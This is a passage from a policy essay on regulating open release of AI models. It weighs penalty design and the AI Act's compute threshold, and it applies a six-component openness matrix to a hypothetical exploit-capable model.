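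The analysis by Qiu and colleagues also leaves out the danger of misuse, which they acknowledge a regulator must consider. This omission matters most for their advice to adjust penalties to a model's performance so that developers of strong models can't treat the penalties as a routine business expense. Followed literally, this advice would put the most pressure to release on the companies with the most capable models. The AI Act does the opposite by ending the exemption above 10^25 operations, which is the better rule for hazardous capabilities.

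### Judging each component separately

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that a single scale of openness misleads lawmakers. They divide AI into six groups of components: data, model artifacts such as weights, source code, documentation, metadata (including information about performance) and infrastructure. They propose a matrix that records how open each one is, and consider openness in light of five policy goals: public safety, innovation and international competition, wider access, accountability, and national security.

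The table shows one way to apply their approach to a hypothetical company whose model can write exploits as well as Claude Mythos Preview.

| Component | Goals that favour release | Goals that favour restriction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Innovation, wider access, accountability | Public safety, national security | Withhold, but let vetted auditors test them on the company's machines |
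| Data | Innovation, accountability | Public safety and national security, for hacking material | Publish ordinary text where the law allows; withhold worked exploits and hacking exercises |
| Source code | Innovation, accountability | Public safety, for code that teaches or detects hacking skills | Publish the general training code; withhold those parts |
| Documentation | All five | Public safety, for working attack methods | Publish without the attack methods |
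| Test results and other metadata | Public safety, accountability | National security, for flaws nobody has repaired | Publish scores; withhold test answers and unrepaired flaws |
| Infrastructure, including the hosted service | Innovation, wider access | Public safety, national security | Admit vetted defenders first and the public once safeguards work |

The company would thus withhold the weights but publish much else. Anthropic did much the same with Mythos Preview's weights, service and model card, but this approach would also push a developer to publish harmless data and code. Publishing them wouldn't help a company qualify for the AI Act's exemption if it withholds the weights. If its model is above the threshold, the company has the same duties whether it publishes everything else or nothing.

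The approach requires 30 separate judgements, one for each pairing of six component groups with five goals, and two careful officials could disagree about many of them. A company can estimate its training computation before training, but it can't easily predict how a regulator will weigh accountability against national security. Components can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a rich laboratory abroad might use the published code and data to build most of the model, then add the missing hacking exercises itself.

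Nobel and colleagues have the stronger case on documentation, where mistakes do little harm and the components are easy to separate. Lawmakers could keep the computing threshold as a trigger for safety testing and lift each documentation duty only for developers who have already published the same information. A company that released only its weights would still have to explain how it trained them.
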